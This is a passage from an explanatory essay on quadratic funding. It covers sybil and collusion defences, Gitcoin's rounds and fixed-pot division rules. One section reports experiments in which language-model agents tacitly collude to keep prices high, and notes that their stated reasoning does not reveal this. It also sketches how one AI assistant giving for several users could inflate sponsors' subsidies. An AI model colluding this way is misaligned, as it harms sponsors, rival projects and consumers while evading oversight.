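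CO-QF was also tested in simulations of 25 people, in five groups of five, deciding how much to give to one project with logarithmic benefits and an unlimited subsidy. The simulations varied how much people cared about everyone else combined, from a tenth as much as they cared about themselves to twice as much, and how much of that sympathy went to their own group. Each setting had 50 trials. At every level of sympathy, CO-QF came closer to the largest possible benefit than quadratic funding or ordinary giving did, even when the groups were a poor guide to who cared about whom.

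The result is plausible when sympathy is strong, but surprising when it is weak. At the lowest level of sympathy, quadratic funding overspends by only about a tenth, which does little harm. CO-QF, however, should underfund the project for the same reason it fails when Ana and Ben act separately. The simulations had only one project, so they did not test whether CO-QF stops one group from taking money from others.

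### Checking identities and hiding votes

Buterin and colleagues regard identity checks as essential, since without them the first fraudster could empty the pool. They also suggest auditing small groups that receive large subsidies, with fines big enough to deter fraud even though some fraudsters escape. If auditors catch one fraud in ten, the fine must be more than ten times the gain.

Each kind of check has a drawback. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants*, by an organiser of such rounds, describes several. A refundable deposit for each account shuts out people who can't afford it, while attackers can borrow the money. A login from an outside company is convenient, but attackers may find a way to send payments without going through the website. Registering voters in advance is probably the most reliable method, but fewer people take part if they have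 to sign up before they see the projects. Stricter checks also require more personal information, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes existing attempts to reconcile identity checks with privacy as imperfect.

Porobov (2026), in *The Price of Forgery*, proposes comparing identity checks by the dollar cost of forging an identity they would accept. A check that costs more than $100 to get past would be enough to stop Chi, who gains $100 from each extra name. It might not stop someone running a sham project, because each new identity raises the subsidy on all the others. If α = 0.1 and each gift is $10, then 20 false identities earn $19 each but 200 earn $199 each, so a check that is good enough for a small round may fail in a large one.

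In *Identity Infrastructure*, a report for Gitcoin, Owocki (2026) calls telling people apart the biggest bottleneck in democratic funding. Newer proposals often don't try to solve this problem. *Resourced Authority*, for example, assumes that its contributors are distinct people and that an outside system deals with collusion.

Even a perfect identity check can't stop real people from selling their support. *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* (Jiajia, Lessa Bernardineli and Emmett, 2022) describes two defences. One is to reduce the subsidy when two donors support similar sets of projects, but this also hurts genuine communities. The other is to let people report anyone who asks them to cheat, since a single informant can expose a scheme.

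A third defence is to discourage bribery. *Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure* (MACI) is a secret voting system, which organisers can also use to let people direct money to projects. Participants encrypt their votes. A coordinator decrypts and counts them, then publishes the result with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the count is correct without revealing any vote. People can also secretly replace the key they vote with, so a vote they show to a briber may no longer count. PSE's *Welcome to MACI* explains that bribers then have less reason to pay, because they can't check whether they got the vote they paid for.

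Secrecy would also make the cartel of a hundred harder to police. Its members would see that the total had fallen by $19,900, but not who was responsible. In a ring of two or three projects, however, the published totals might be enough to identify the cheat. Secrecy does nothing about people who trust or care about each other, since they don't need proof. It also means that only the coordinator can see the giving patterns that CO-QF and auditors rely on.

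According to WhiteHat, Tan and colleagues in *Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure*, the system protects against collusion only if the coordinator is honest, though even a dishonest one can't block votes or change the result. It also assumes that someone else has already checked that each voter has only one key. *Collusion-Resistant Impartial Selection Protocol (CRISP)* proposes replacing the coordinator with a committee, so that votes stay secret unless enough of its members are dishonest.

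### When one AI gives on everyone's behalf

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi let the same AI assistant decide how much each of them gives, and it does the best it can for the three of them together. If an outside sponsor pays the subsidy, the assistant gives 3,600 in each person's name and the project receives 32,400. The three gain 5,000 more than they would if they acted separately, and the sponsor pays 19,400 more. If the pool is limited, much of that money comes from other people's projects.

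None of the defences works well here. All three are real people, so they pass any identity check. Nobody can defect, because the assistant makes all the payments. None of them needs to know about the plan, so there may be nobody to report it. Secret voting doesn't help either, because the assistant casts the votes.

An assistant could increase the subsidy without trying to. Pasquini proves that if people have fixed amounts to give, they attract the largest subsidy when they all divide their money among projects in the same proportions. Two people who each give $100 to the same project attract a $200 subsidy, but they attract none if they choose different projects that nobody else supports. An assistant that recommended the same good projects to all its users would therefore produce the most expensive pattern of giving.

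If the three have to pay the full cost themselves, coordination is harmless. The assistant weighs their total benefit of 120√F against the cost F and chooses F = 3,600. Buterin and colleagues point out more generally that ordinary giving is already efficient when people's interests align perfectly. A sponsor could get the same result by treating the assistant as one donor, because the assistant would then give 3,600 and attract no subsidy.

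However, an assistant that billed people according to benefit would give Chi a reason to mislead it. Treating everyone who uses the same assistant as one donor would again penalise people who agree independently, on a much larger scale. If two companies' assistants served a whole town, the sponsor would count only two donors. Organisations that vote with tokens haven't settled this question either. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that none limits the share of votes that AI agents may control.

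Giving each person a separate assistant would restore independence only if the assistants didn't learn to cooperate. The best evidence comes from simulated markets, in which AI sellers can all profit by keeping prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models did this partly to avoid price wars, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions had a large effect on prices. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) automatically refined the instructions to increase profit. The agents then colluded more steadily, and continued to do so in new markets.

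Differences between agents sometimes reduce collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two copies of a model with long-term goals set prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one had a short-term goal, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. Three copies charged more than two, but five charged only 3% above the competitive level.

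Using models from different companies is a less reliable safeguard. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four sellers compete for 200 rounds without communicating, using each company's cheapest model. The figures show how much of the extra profit available from perfect collusion the sellers captured when all four used the same model:

| Model used by all four sellers | Share of the extra profit |
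|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | none |

The GPT sellers failed because they charged too much even for a monopoly, not because they competed. On average, mixed markets were no less collusive than markets with a single model.

It is also unclear whether telling agents not to collude is enough. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction changed GPT-5-mini's behaviour. Lee cites another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which a ban in the instructions did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.

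None of these experiments involved a matching pool, which may have thousands of donors instead of two to five sellers. The result for five sellers suggests that so many separate assistants would struggle to coordinate without messaging each other. But the personal agents that Krier hopes will bargain for everyone would have to exchange messages constantly, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, reports that AI sellers in one simulated auction colluded much more when they could message each other. The survey also warns that organisers can't detect collusion just by reading the agents' reasoning. In another experiment it describes, even the model whose stated reasoning best matched its behaviour kept prices above the competitive level.

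## What quadratic funding did with real money

Despite these weaknesses, sponsors have used quadratic funding to divide real money since February 2019. Most have used Gitcoin, which developed around the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and mainly supports free software.

### How a round works

Gitcoin gets the matching pool from software foundations, charities and companies. Miller and colleagues say the pool is usually $50,000 to $200,000. Round managers, some of them volunteers, check the applications and reject projects that don't qualify. Anyone can then give any amount to any approved project, typically for about two weeks.

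When the donations close, the managers scale all the subsidies down to fit the pool. If the full subsidies add up to ten times the pool, the project that Ana, Ben and Chi support gets $220 instead of $2,200, on top of their $1,400 in gifts.

Most rounds also cap the share of the pool that any one project can take, and pass the excess to projects below the cap. This stops one project from taking everything, but once a popular project reaches the cap, further donations to it attract no subsidy.

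### Growth, and the first attacks

Gitcoin's first round had a pool of $25,000 and 200 donors, and paid out $38,000 including the donors' gifts, according to *gtc retrospective* by Gitcoin's founder, Owocki (2026). *Dispatches from the Quadratic Lands*, a memoir by someone who later helped run the rounds, reports that the pool reached $200,000 by early 2020. It also reports that in round 15, in late 2022, nearly 40,000 people made 465,000 gifts to about 1,500 projects, and Gitcoin distributed $4.4 million. Owocki gives a total of $72 million for the first fifteen rounds. That figure probably includes other Gitcoin programmes, such as hackathons and paid software tasks, since fifteen rounds as large as the fifteenth would total only $66 million.

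Larger pools attracted more fraud. Gitcoin's *Quadratic Funding is under Sybil attack* describes a marked rise in fake accounts in round 9 and a new rule for round 10. Under that rule, donors who did not verify their identity had half the normal effect on the subsidy, and linking their accounts to identity services could raise this to 150% of normal. According to the post, a project's owners can also cheat by splitting it into several smaller projects, each with its own claim on the pool.

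Gitcoin later built Passport, which scores people on evidence such as social media accounts and past activity. Owocki credits it with cutting suspicious activity by roughly 60%. But people now had to collect proofs of identity before giving a few dollars, and the team behind the rounds believed that many gave up. By late 2023, according to *Dispatches from the Quadratic Lands*, the staff were spending more time on fake accounts and spreadsheets than on the programme's purpose.

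All this cost money, which the theory of quadratic funding leaves out. Owocki recalls that Gitcoin at one point spent $1.2 million a month, and he wonders what it got in return. Three months of that spending would be $3.6 million, not far below what round 15 paid out. Much of the money presumably went to software and other ventures, so the rounds themselves probably cost less.

### Donors who wanted something else

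Identity checks don't help when real people give for reasons unrelated to a project's value. In June 2023 Gitcoin ran a "Citizens" round to reward people for work they had already done for its community. It distributed about $103,000 and attracted more than 17,000 donors. Owocki reports that over half of them were mainly hoping for an *airdrop*, a free distribution of new tokens to accounts with a record of activity. These donors gave their own money and broke no rules. But people who give to build up a record have little reason to care which project they support, so the formula was partly measuring hopes of a token reward.

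Owocki doesn't explain how anyone established the donors' motives, and people can like a project and also want tokens. But if the estimate is even roughly right, Gitcoin's donor numbers from those years overstate how many people cared about the projects, and part of the later fall was the departure of donors who hadn't cared about them.

A month later, a pilot on the social network Lens let people send small tips in place of "likes" and topped them up from a $10,000 pool. It drew 581 contributions from 181 people. Automated fake accounts appeared almost at once, faster than the organisers could respond, even though the pool held only about $55 per participant. Owocki doesn't say how much they took, but says the small scale limited the damage.

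### CO-QF in practice

Gitcoin had already tried reducing the subsidy for pairs of donors who supported similar projects. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* reports that this kind of rule made the leading projects 20–30% less dominant. In late 2023 Gitcoin introduced CO-QF, which gives less weight to support from people in the same groups.

Managers could keep the old formula, switch to CO-QF or blend the two. Of the next 38 rounds, 32 used CO-QF or a blend, and those rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. Miller and colleagues describe this as 89% adoption, which fits the share of the money, but the share of rounds was 84%.

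The managers' choice is weak evidence about whether the money went to better projects. *Dispatches from the Quadratic Lands* praises CO-QF partly for saving work, since one person could now run a large round and finish the results without waiting for Gitcoin's data team. Its author used CO-QF for the blockchain network Sei, whose fund distributed $1.3 million to 515 recipients in 2024.

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight round managers. Six complained that plain quadratic funding over-rewarded popular projects, and three of those six considered this unfair. One of the six added that popularity fades, because a project that attracts attention but never delivers loses its donors after a round or two. Another manager had no complaints about plain quadratic funding. All eight nevertheless thought CO-QF divided the money better, and five said it gave a clearer picture of what would benefit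 the whole community.

Half of the managers also worried that CO-QF weakened participation. Under the old formula, one said, "a dollar to a project might mean they end up generating $100". Under CO-QF a gift may add nothing to the subsidy, so donors have less reason to be excited and projects have less reason to seek them out. Two managers saw the opposite effect, because CO-QF rewards support from people who give to several projects, which encourages everyone to look beyond their own favourite.

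Miller and colleagues took some care to avoid flattering answers. They interviewed volunteers rather than Gitcoin's staff, picked people they had not consulted before, and asked open questions. But they were assessing their own invention, and one of them had worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing the final version. The managers could say whether the results looked right to them, but their impressions don't establish what the projects went on to achieve.

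Some applicants were less happy. In a reply to Owocki's retrospective, a fundraiser for ICDevs.org, a group working on a rival network, recalls that in several Gitcoin rounds the matching rules gave its supporters little weight because few of them were regular Ethereum users. The group felt penalised for trying to build a bridge from outside Ethereum. The fundraiser doesn't say which version of the rules was in force, but CO-QF would certainly give such supporters little weight if they came to back only one project.

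### Fewer donors, and several rules at once

In 2025 Gitcoin closed the division that built its funding software. It said the grants would continue, according to The Block's *Ethereum public goods funding protocol Gitcoin winding down its software division*. Gitcoin reported that 9,991 donors had given $95,278 in round 23 that year. For round 24, in October, the quadratic funding moved to Giveth, another crowdfunding platform. *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* reports that 1,286 donors gave $36,657 to 64 projects, and that their donations guided how a $300,000 pool was divided.

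The table compares these rounds with the first one, a smaller round at Giveth in March 2025, and a 2026 round for security projects.

| | Projects | Donors | Given by donors | Matching pool | Pool per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, 2019 | 86 | 200 | about $13,000 | $25,000 | $1.90 |
| Giveth, March 2025 | 103 | 744 | $28,890 | $80,000 | $2.80 |
| Round 23, 2025 | 235 | 9,991 | $95,278 | over $600,000 | $6.30 |
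| Round 24 at Giveth, 2025 | 64 | 1,286 | $36,657 | $300,000 | $8.20 |
| Ethereum security, 2026 | 134 | 3,934 | over $315,000 | about $1.3 million | about $4 |

Too much else changed between rounds 23 and 24 to blame the fall on CO-QF. Gitcoin points to fewer projects and hard times in cryptocurrency. The move to Giveth must also have mattered. Giveth's *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025) shows that its March round, with more projects, had attracted even fewer donors. Other rounds did well under CO-QF. An Asian round in 2024 relied on it entirely and attracted 3,900 donors, and people gave more than three times as much in the 2026 security round as in round 23.

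A shortage of donors also makes fraud more attractive. The pool per donor rose fivefold in a year, from about $60 in round 23 to $233 in round 24 and $330 in the security round. These averages are only a rough guide to how much money someone could steer with a convincing false identity.

Giveth therefore required an identity score, ignored gifts under $1 and used CO-QF. Its staff then searched by hand for fake donors that these measures had missed, and found that removing them made no practical difference to the results. This is encouraging, but it covers only the fake donors they found.

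Round 24 at Giveth consisted of two competitions, one for tools that software developers use and one for *interoperability* software, which lets different networks work together. In the tools competition, ten of the 55 projects reached the $10,000 cap. Together they took $100,000 of the $200,000 pool, so the cap rather than the formula determined how half the money was divided. Human Passport (formerly Passport) had the most supporters, with gifts from 604 of the 1,028 donors. Many of them had just used it to qualify, which may have made it easy to remember.

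The interoperability competition had 328 donors and $100,000 for 23 projects. Its organisers were disappointed with where the money went. According to Gitcoin, it clustered around analytics and other visible tools, and the organisers concluded that quadratic funding alone was "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers" of infrastructure. A donor can open a dashboard and decide whether it is useful, but far fewer people can judge code that only other programs use, even if everyone depends on it. Most of the people who would benefit from work on that code probably don't know it exists.

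Another part of round 24 funded privacy projects and used the secret voting system MACI. The organisers accepted 93 of 121 applicants. People cast 7,427 votes, and the projects received about 35 ETH (Ethereum's currency), with 18% going to the most successful one. The organisers had trouble setting up the voting software and thought the funding pool was too small. The round showed that secret voting can handle nearly a hundred projects, but nobody can tell from the results whether it deterred bribery, because they would look the same whether bribery failed or nobody tried it. dwddao and colleagues think MACI is still too awkward for very large votes.

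The two competitions at Giveth accounted for a sixth of the $1.8 million on offer in round 24. Gitcoin split the rest among areas with their own managers and rules. Their methods included paying for work already done and Deep Funding, in which people and software judge how much projects depend on one another. Gitcoin had promoted quadratic funding for six years and now treated it as one method among several.

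### Giving experts more weight

The largest round of 2026 ran from 23 April to 14 May and paid for work on Ethereum's security. Most of its 637 ETH matching pool came from an endowment described in Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026). The endowment was built on more than 75,000 ETH that nobody had claimed after a 2016 hack. The fund expects to earn about $8 million a year, a source of income that few other sponsors of shared projects have, so it can keep paying subsidies without raising new money.

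*Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) describes the round's rules. Its publisher, EtherWorld, is a media partner of Giveth, which ran the round. Before donors could give, reviewers narrowed more than 250 applications to 134. The organisers used CO-QF, capped each project at 5% of the pool and guaranteed each at least a third of an ETH. They also gave four times the normal weight to donations from 200 recognised security specialists, of whom 172 took part.

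In the theory of quadratic funding, a specialist's gift should count the same as anyone else's, because each gift reflects what the project is worth to the giver. Giving specialists extra weight makes sense only if most donors can't tell which projects would help them, as the interoperability organisers had found. The round then relies on specialists' judgment of the projects as well as on what the projects are worth to donors.

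The specialists weren't all spending their own money, either. Giveth's *A Month Focused on Ethereum Security* thanks a company called CertiK for giving them $50,000 to donate, equal to about a sixth of the total donated in the round. Like vouchers, donations made with someone else's money show which projects people prefer but not how much those projects are worth to them.

No project exceeded the cap. The leader, an emergency response service called SEAL 911, received about 31 ETH. But four of the top ten projects carried the SEAL name, and a cap on each project does little to limit an organisation that enters several. All four may have deserved their money, though EtherWorld suggests that future rounds watch for multiple entries from one organisation.

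Gitcoin's plans kept changing in 2026. Early in the year, it intended to hold round 25 in the second quarter, with about 70% of the money coming from outside Gitcoin. It also proposed to retire the name of its grants programme, warning that carrying on as before could be "a drift toward irrelevance". By the middle of the year, it was moving the programme towards local, real-world projects, with a first round planned for October (Gitcoin, 2026). Owocki wrote in July that the market for this kind of funding was "on life support" because investors had moved their money to AI.

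### Outside cryptocurrency

Gitcoin had tried local projects before. In Boulder, Colorado, a team raised $43,000 for businesses that the pandemic had hurt. This showed that people there were willing to take part. *Downtown Stimulus* (Owocki, 2024) goes further than that evidence allows when it takes the project as proof that quadratic funding works in mainstream America. Businesses are also an odd choice for the subsidy, since they can charge their customers.

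In a trial by Gitcoin and the group city3 in Oakland, California, more than 240 people gave about $4,000 to seven charities, or roughly $17 per person. UNICEF's Office of Innovation ran a much bigger pilot with Gitcoin for free software and similar goods. Gitcoin's *Case Studies* reports more than 15,500 donors, but because Gitcoin was a partner, many of them may have been its platform's regular users.

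Environmental groups have come closest to using quadratic funding regularly. In 2024, the second round run by an organisation called Ma Earth attracted 931 donors, who gave just over $30,000 to 30 land and ocean projects. Their donations guided how a further $200,000 was divided. Ma Earth accepted PayPal, so people could give without owning cryptocurrency. A climate round earlier that year had lost many of its donors when Gitcoin did not run its usual software round at the same time. The organisers of a round for civic research reported the same problem. Many people had evidently come to fund software and given to other causes while they were there.

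City governments have preferred quadratic voting, a related system in which people spend a fixed allowance of credits on votes, and each extra vote for the same option takes more credits than the last. In Harlem, 1,104 residents used it to divide part of a New York council district's budget, according to *Dispatches from the Quadratic Lands*. Taiwan has used it since 2019 to rank finalists in a national competition for public projects. Each citizen gets 99 credits, one fewer than they would need to cast ten votes for the same finalist. Legislators in Nashville and two Brazilian cities have tried using it to set priorities.

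A government has good reasons to use credits instead of donations. It already has tax money, and letting richer residents buy more influence over a public budget would be awkward. It also knows who its residents are, which solves Gitcoin's biggest problem. But credits have the same drawback as vouchers, so the Harlem vote couldn't show whether any project was worth its cost.

### Did the money reach the right projects?

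Gitcoin's supporters point to its early successes. The trading service 1inch received $50,000 when its founders were still sleeping at hackathon venues, and has since handled more than $250 billion in trades. Uniswap, now one of the best-known trading services of this kind, also had early support, as did several widely used programming tools. But Gitcoin has funded thousands of projects, and a few would probably have flourished under any funding rule. Nobody knows which of the successful ones would have found the money elsewhere.

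Almost all the evidence comes from people with a stake in quadratic funding. Organisers wrote most of the 45 reports in Gitcoin's collection, and they have good reason to stress how much they raised, though many are frank about what went wrong. Academic work is scarce. Pasquini analysed Gitcoin's donation records, and Miller and colleagues mention Kelsie Nabben's ethnography of how Gitcoin governs itself.

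A fair test would randomly assign similar projects to quadratic funding or another rule, such as a panel of experts with the same budget, and compare the results a few years later. None of the rounds described here did this. Giveth has published a dashboard where anyone can change the settings of the security round and see how the money would have been divided. This is useful for comparing formulas, but the results hold only if people would have made the same gifts under different rules, and the argument for quadratic funding is that people give differently when the rules change.

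Even a perfect experiment would have to choose a measure of success. dwddao and colleagues, some of whom are involved in running such programmes, estimate that Ethereum's funding schemes have distributed more than $150 million. They see "no clear winners" among the rules and call for common measures so that funders can compare them. One reader asked in reply what the $150 million had been meant to achieve.

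Quadratic funding counts only the people who heard about a round, owned the right kind of account, passed the identity check and cared enough to give. Millions of people may rely on a piece of free software without meeting any of these conditions, and the formula treats its value to them as zero.

The standard quadratic funding formula doesn't account for people who oppose a project. Gitcoin's case studies include Tornado Cash, a tool for making private payments that received quadratic funding before the US Treasury sanctioned it. Donations to it earned the usual subsidy, even though some people thought the tool mainly helped criminals.

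## People who disagree about what is worth funding

People can disagree about a tool like Tornado Cash, which makes payments private. One person might value that privacy at $5 and another at $500. Two people who find the tool useful might disagree about whether to spend a common pot on it or on something else. Others might think it does harm and want it to get nothing.

Differences in how much people value a project are the easiest to handle. Lindahl prices, the VCG mechanism and quadratic funding all allow for Ana wanting a project three times as much as Chi does. They work less well when a project harms some people, or when people want to spend a fixed pot of money on different things.

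### Paying to stop a project

Suppose the project is a concert hall beside Chi's home. It is worth the usual 2a√F to Ana and Ben, but Chi's a is −10, so the hall harms Chi by 20√F. The three values of a add up to 40, so the efficient level of funding is 1,600. Under the standard quadratic formula, Ana gives 900, Ben gives 400 and the hall receives 2,500. Chi loses 1,000 and has no way to object.

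Buterin and colleagues describe a version in which people can also pay to reduce a project's funding. The allocator subtracts the square roots of these payments instead of adding them. Chi does best by paying 100, and the hall receives

(√900 + √400 − √100)² = 40² = 1,600.

An opponent keeps paying until one more dollar would prevent exactly a dollar of harm. If harm counts as negative value, the marginal values again add up to one dollar, so the funding level is efficient. The sponsor's subsidy also falls, from 1,200 to 200.

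Chi still loses 900: 800 in harm and the payment of 100. The VCG mechanism without cost shares has the same result, because Chi's objection costs Ana and Ben 100. Under both rules, people who live next to a nuisance have to pay to reduce it. Lindahl prices would compensate them instead, but in this example no price works. Chi would receive 25 cents for every dollar spent on the hall, and the first dollars do the most harm. Beyond 1,600, each dollar would bring Chi more compensation than harm, so Chi would ask for a hall of unlimited size. Lindahl prices work better when each dollar does more damage than the last.

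The case for negative contributions is that some projects pollute, offend or do worse, as hate speech does, and the law can deal with only some of this harm. Buterin and colleagues add that negative contributions would let anyone who spotted a fraudulent project act as a "vigilante enforcer" and cut its funding.

If people can pay to oppose a project, they could cheaply defund things they merely dislike. Quadratic funding favours many small gifts, so it would favour many small objections too. If ten members of an unpopular religious group each give $10 to a community centre, the full formula awards it $1,000. If 317 neighbours then pay one cent each to oppose it, a total of $3.17, the centre gets nothing. Buterin and colleagues accept that free speech and similar protections may be good reasons to distrust such vigilantes.

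When the matching pool is limited, people also have a reason to spend money against projects that do no harm. Suppose two projects each have a hundred supporters who give $1 each, and a pool of $10,000 is divided in proportion to what the formula would award. Each project gets $5,000 from the pool. If a supporter of the first project gives it another $100, that project ends up with $532 more. If the supporter spends the $100 against the second project instead, the first gains $525, almost as much, and the second loses $525.

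The formula also breaks down when opposition outweighs support. If Chi's a were −60, the hall should get nothing, and Chi could bring that about by paying 2,500. But Ana and Ben would then be giving money for no result, so they would stop. Chi would stop too, Ana and Ben would start again, and the contributions would never settle. (The organiser would also have to treat a negative total as zero, since squaring it would turn overwhelming opposition into funding.)

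### Dividing a fixed pot

Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a non-profit organisation of their choice. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 10 million did so in 2017, directing over €300 million in total. Each taxpayer can name only one organisation, although many would be happy with several. Suppose two taxpayers direct equal amounts, and one likes A and C while the other likes B and C. If the first names A and the second names B, each has only their own money going to an organisation they like. They could double that amount for both of them by naming C.

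An allocator that knew what everyone liked could find such overlaps, but if it gave the whole pot to the project with the highest total value, a minority could get nothing. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi put in $100 each. A dollar spent on project X is worth $1 to Ana and $1 to Ben, a dollar spent on Y is worth $1 to Chi, and a dollar spent on Z is worth 60 cents to each of the three. Each dollar therefore produces $2 of value on X, $1 on Y and $1.80 on Z, so X gets all $300 and Chi gets nothing. The VCG mechanism would also choose X. It would charge Ana and Ben $60 each, because without either of them it would have chosen Z, but Chi would still get nothing in return for the $100.

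Brandl and colleagues recommend the *Nash product rule*, from John Nash's theory of bargaining. The allocator multiplies together the value each person would get from a division and chooses the division with the largest product. Leaving anyone with nothing would make the product zero. If contributions differ, the allocator first raises each person's value to the power of their contribution, so larger contributors count for more.

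In the example, the rule gives 50 to X and 250 to Z. To check this, take each person's contribution, multiply it by what a dollar for the project is worth to them, and divide by their total value. At the best division, these figures add up to exactly 1 for every project that gets money, and to no more than 1 for the others:

- X: 100/200 + 100/200 = 1
- Y: 100/150 ≈ 0.67
- Z: 60/200 + 60/200 + 60/150 = 1

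| | X | Y | Z | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Value to Chi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives alone | 200 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Highest total value | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Nash product | 50 | 0 | 250 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Nash product, but Ana gives to X separately | 100 | 0 | 200 | 220 | 220 | 120 |
| Nash product, but Ana understates Z | 133 | 0 | 167 | 233 | 233 | 100 |

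The Nash product rule makes Chi better off than if everyone gave alone, and it makes nobody worse off. The result is *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other division would help one person without hurting another. It isn't efficient in the sense used so far, because the total value would be higher if X got everything.

The rule also determines where each person's money goes. Ana gets a quarter of her value from X and three-quarters from Z, so 25 of her 100 goes to X and 75 to Z. The same is true of Ben, and all of Chi's money goes to Z. Brandl and colleagues prove that such a split always exists and never sends anyone's money to a project that is worthless to them. This matters when donors control their own money and the allocator can only make recommendations, because donors would probably ignore advice to fund something they don't want.

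### Reasons to hold back or lie

The main theorem in *Funding Public Projects* is about whether people should contribute at all. If people list the projects they approve of, each extra dollar someone contributes raises the funding of their approved projects by at least a dollar, and possibly more, because the allocator may also redirect other people's money. The guarantee is weaker if people like some projects more than others. An extra dollar then brings them at least as much value as a dollar spent on the least valuable project they would accept.

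For Ana, that is 60 cents, which isn't enough to keep her contributing to the pot. If she withdraws and gives her 100 directly to X, the allocator divides only Ben's and Chi's money, and the best compromise between them is to spend it all on Z. Ana then gets 100 from X and 120 from Z, a total of 220 instead of 200. Brandl and colleagues prove that no Pareto efficient rule can always match what people would get by spending an extra dollar on their favourite project.

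Ana can also stay in and lie. If she says that a dollar for Z is worth 25 cents to her instead of 60, the allocator moves money to X to make up for the value she appears to lose. The true value she gets rises to 233, while Chi's falls to 100, the same as giving alone. But if Ana claimed that Z was worthless to her, the allocator would drop the compromise and she would be back at 200.

Brandl and colleagues cite a 1980 proof by Aanund Hylland that every efficient rule for dividing a pot, including the Nash product, gives people reasons to lie unless one person decides everything. The VCG mechanism avoids this result by charging people for their influence, but it can't do that here because all the money is already in the pot.

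People have fewer ways to lie when they only list the projects they approve of. But four members of the same team proved in 2021 that no truthful and Pareto efficient rule can guarantee that every contributor sees some money go to at least one project they approve of. The table shows which properties a rule can combine with such lists.

| Rule | Pareto efficient | Spends each person's money only on projects they approve of | Honesty is always best |
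|---|---|---|---|
| The most popular project gets everything | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each person's money is split equally among their approved projects | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each person's money goes to the most popular project on their list | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | No |

Brandl and colleagues give priority to efficiency and set aside the problem of people lying about their preferences. That is reasonable for coworkers who give to charity together, but riskier for a city where campaigners can tell thousands of supporters what to report. The rule also takes the size of the pot as given, so a town couldn't use it to decide how much to raise in taxes. It suits people who have already decided to give something away, such as the Microsoft employees who donated over $110 million in 2020, which their company then matched.

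### The core of a city budget

The three sums that checked the Nash division are also Lindahl prices. Ana and Ben each pay 30 cents of every dollar spent on Z, and Chi pays 40 cents. At these prices, Ana gets $2 of value for each dollar she spends on X or Z, so she has no reason to prefer a different mix. Chi gets $1.50 of value for each dollar Chi spends on Z, and would get no more from Y. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* proved that the Nash division always has Lindahl prices when a project's value rises in direct proportion to its funding.

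The result is in the core because no group could do better with its own share of the pot. Ana and Ben could spend their 200 on X and get 200 each, which they already have. Chi alone could get only 100.

A city can apply the same test to tax money by treating it as though every resident had put in an equal share. If 20% of residents value only cycling projects, those projects must get at least 20% of the budget. A majority can't take everything, as it could if the city funded whatever was most popular. Residents also don't have to measure their values in the same units. If Chi multiplied every reported value by ten, the rule that maximizes total value would move the whole pot to Y, but the Nash division would stay the same.

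The proof assumes that a project can make good use of any amount of money, but most cities vote on projects with fixed costs. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* addresses part of this problem by giving an efficient method for projects that can use only a limited sum.

Without caps, a simple procedure always approaches the division with the largest product, as Thomas Cover proved in 1984 in work on choosing shares for an investment portfolio. It starts with any division of the pot that gives every project something. Each person splits their contribution among the projects in proportion to the value they are getting from each, then repeats this with the new totals. If Ana, Ben and Chi start with 100 for each project, the next division is 125 for X, 62.50 for Y and 112.50 for Z. After ten rounds it is about 90, 10 and 200, and after about forty rounds,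 X is within a dollar of its final 50.

Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, ask whether self-interested agents could reach the core without sharing their values or making agreements. Their example is a telescope shared by several research teams. Each team gets a budget of artificial credits and an AI agent that bids for observations. Suppose an observation costs 100 credits and three teams report values of 50, 40 and 30. The reports total 120, so the observation goes ahead, and the teams pay 42, 33 and 25 credits, in proportion to their reports. The third team could have reported 10, paid 10 and still received the data.

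Onyeze and colleagues show that this free riding does little harm if each agent can only multiply all its values by one fixed number, chosen so that its credits last until the end. The agents then have an equilibrium that is very nearly in the core. If they can use any strategy, the organiser needs a charging rule that makes honest reporting the best strategy, and the guarantee weakens as more teams join. Agents might also fail to reach this equilibrium, because when others spend their credits too fast, it can be best to do the same. The method works only if the organiser can withhold the data from some teams, which rules out most public goods.

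### Why every donor wants to give last

Large donors face the same problem even without a common pot. Investors like to be first into a promising company because they get more of it for their money. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* points out that donors would rather be last, because they can save their money for the things only they care about if others pay for the projects everyone wants.

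Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, launched a platform called Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to try to solve this problem. The platform grew out of the *S-process*, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to turn numerical judgements from funders and advisers into grants. Each adviser estimates how valuable another dollar would be to an applicant at different levels of funding. Before the launch, software based on this approach had helped distribute over $100 million.

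*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a new platform where every funder submits a *funding order*, a list of what they would pay for, in order of priority, until their money ran out. The list can include evaluators as well as projects, so funders can delegate some decisions to people they trust. Evaluators submit their own funding orders and receive 2% of the money they direct. The platform takes another 3%.

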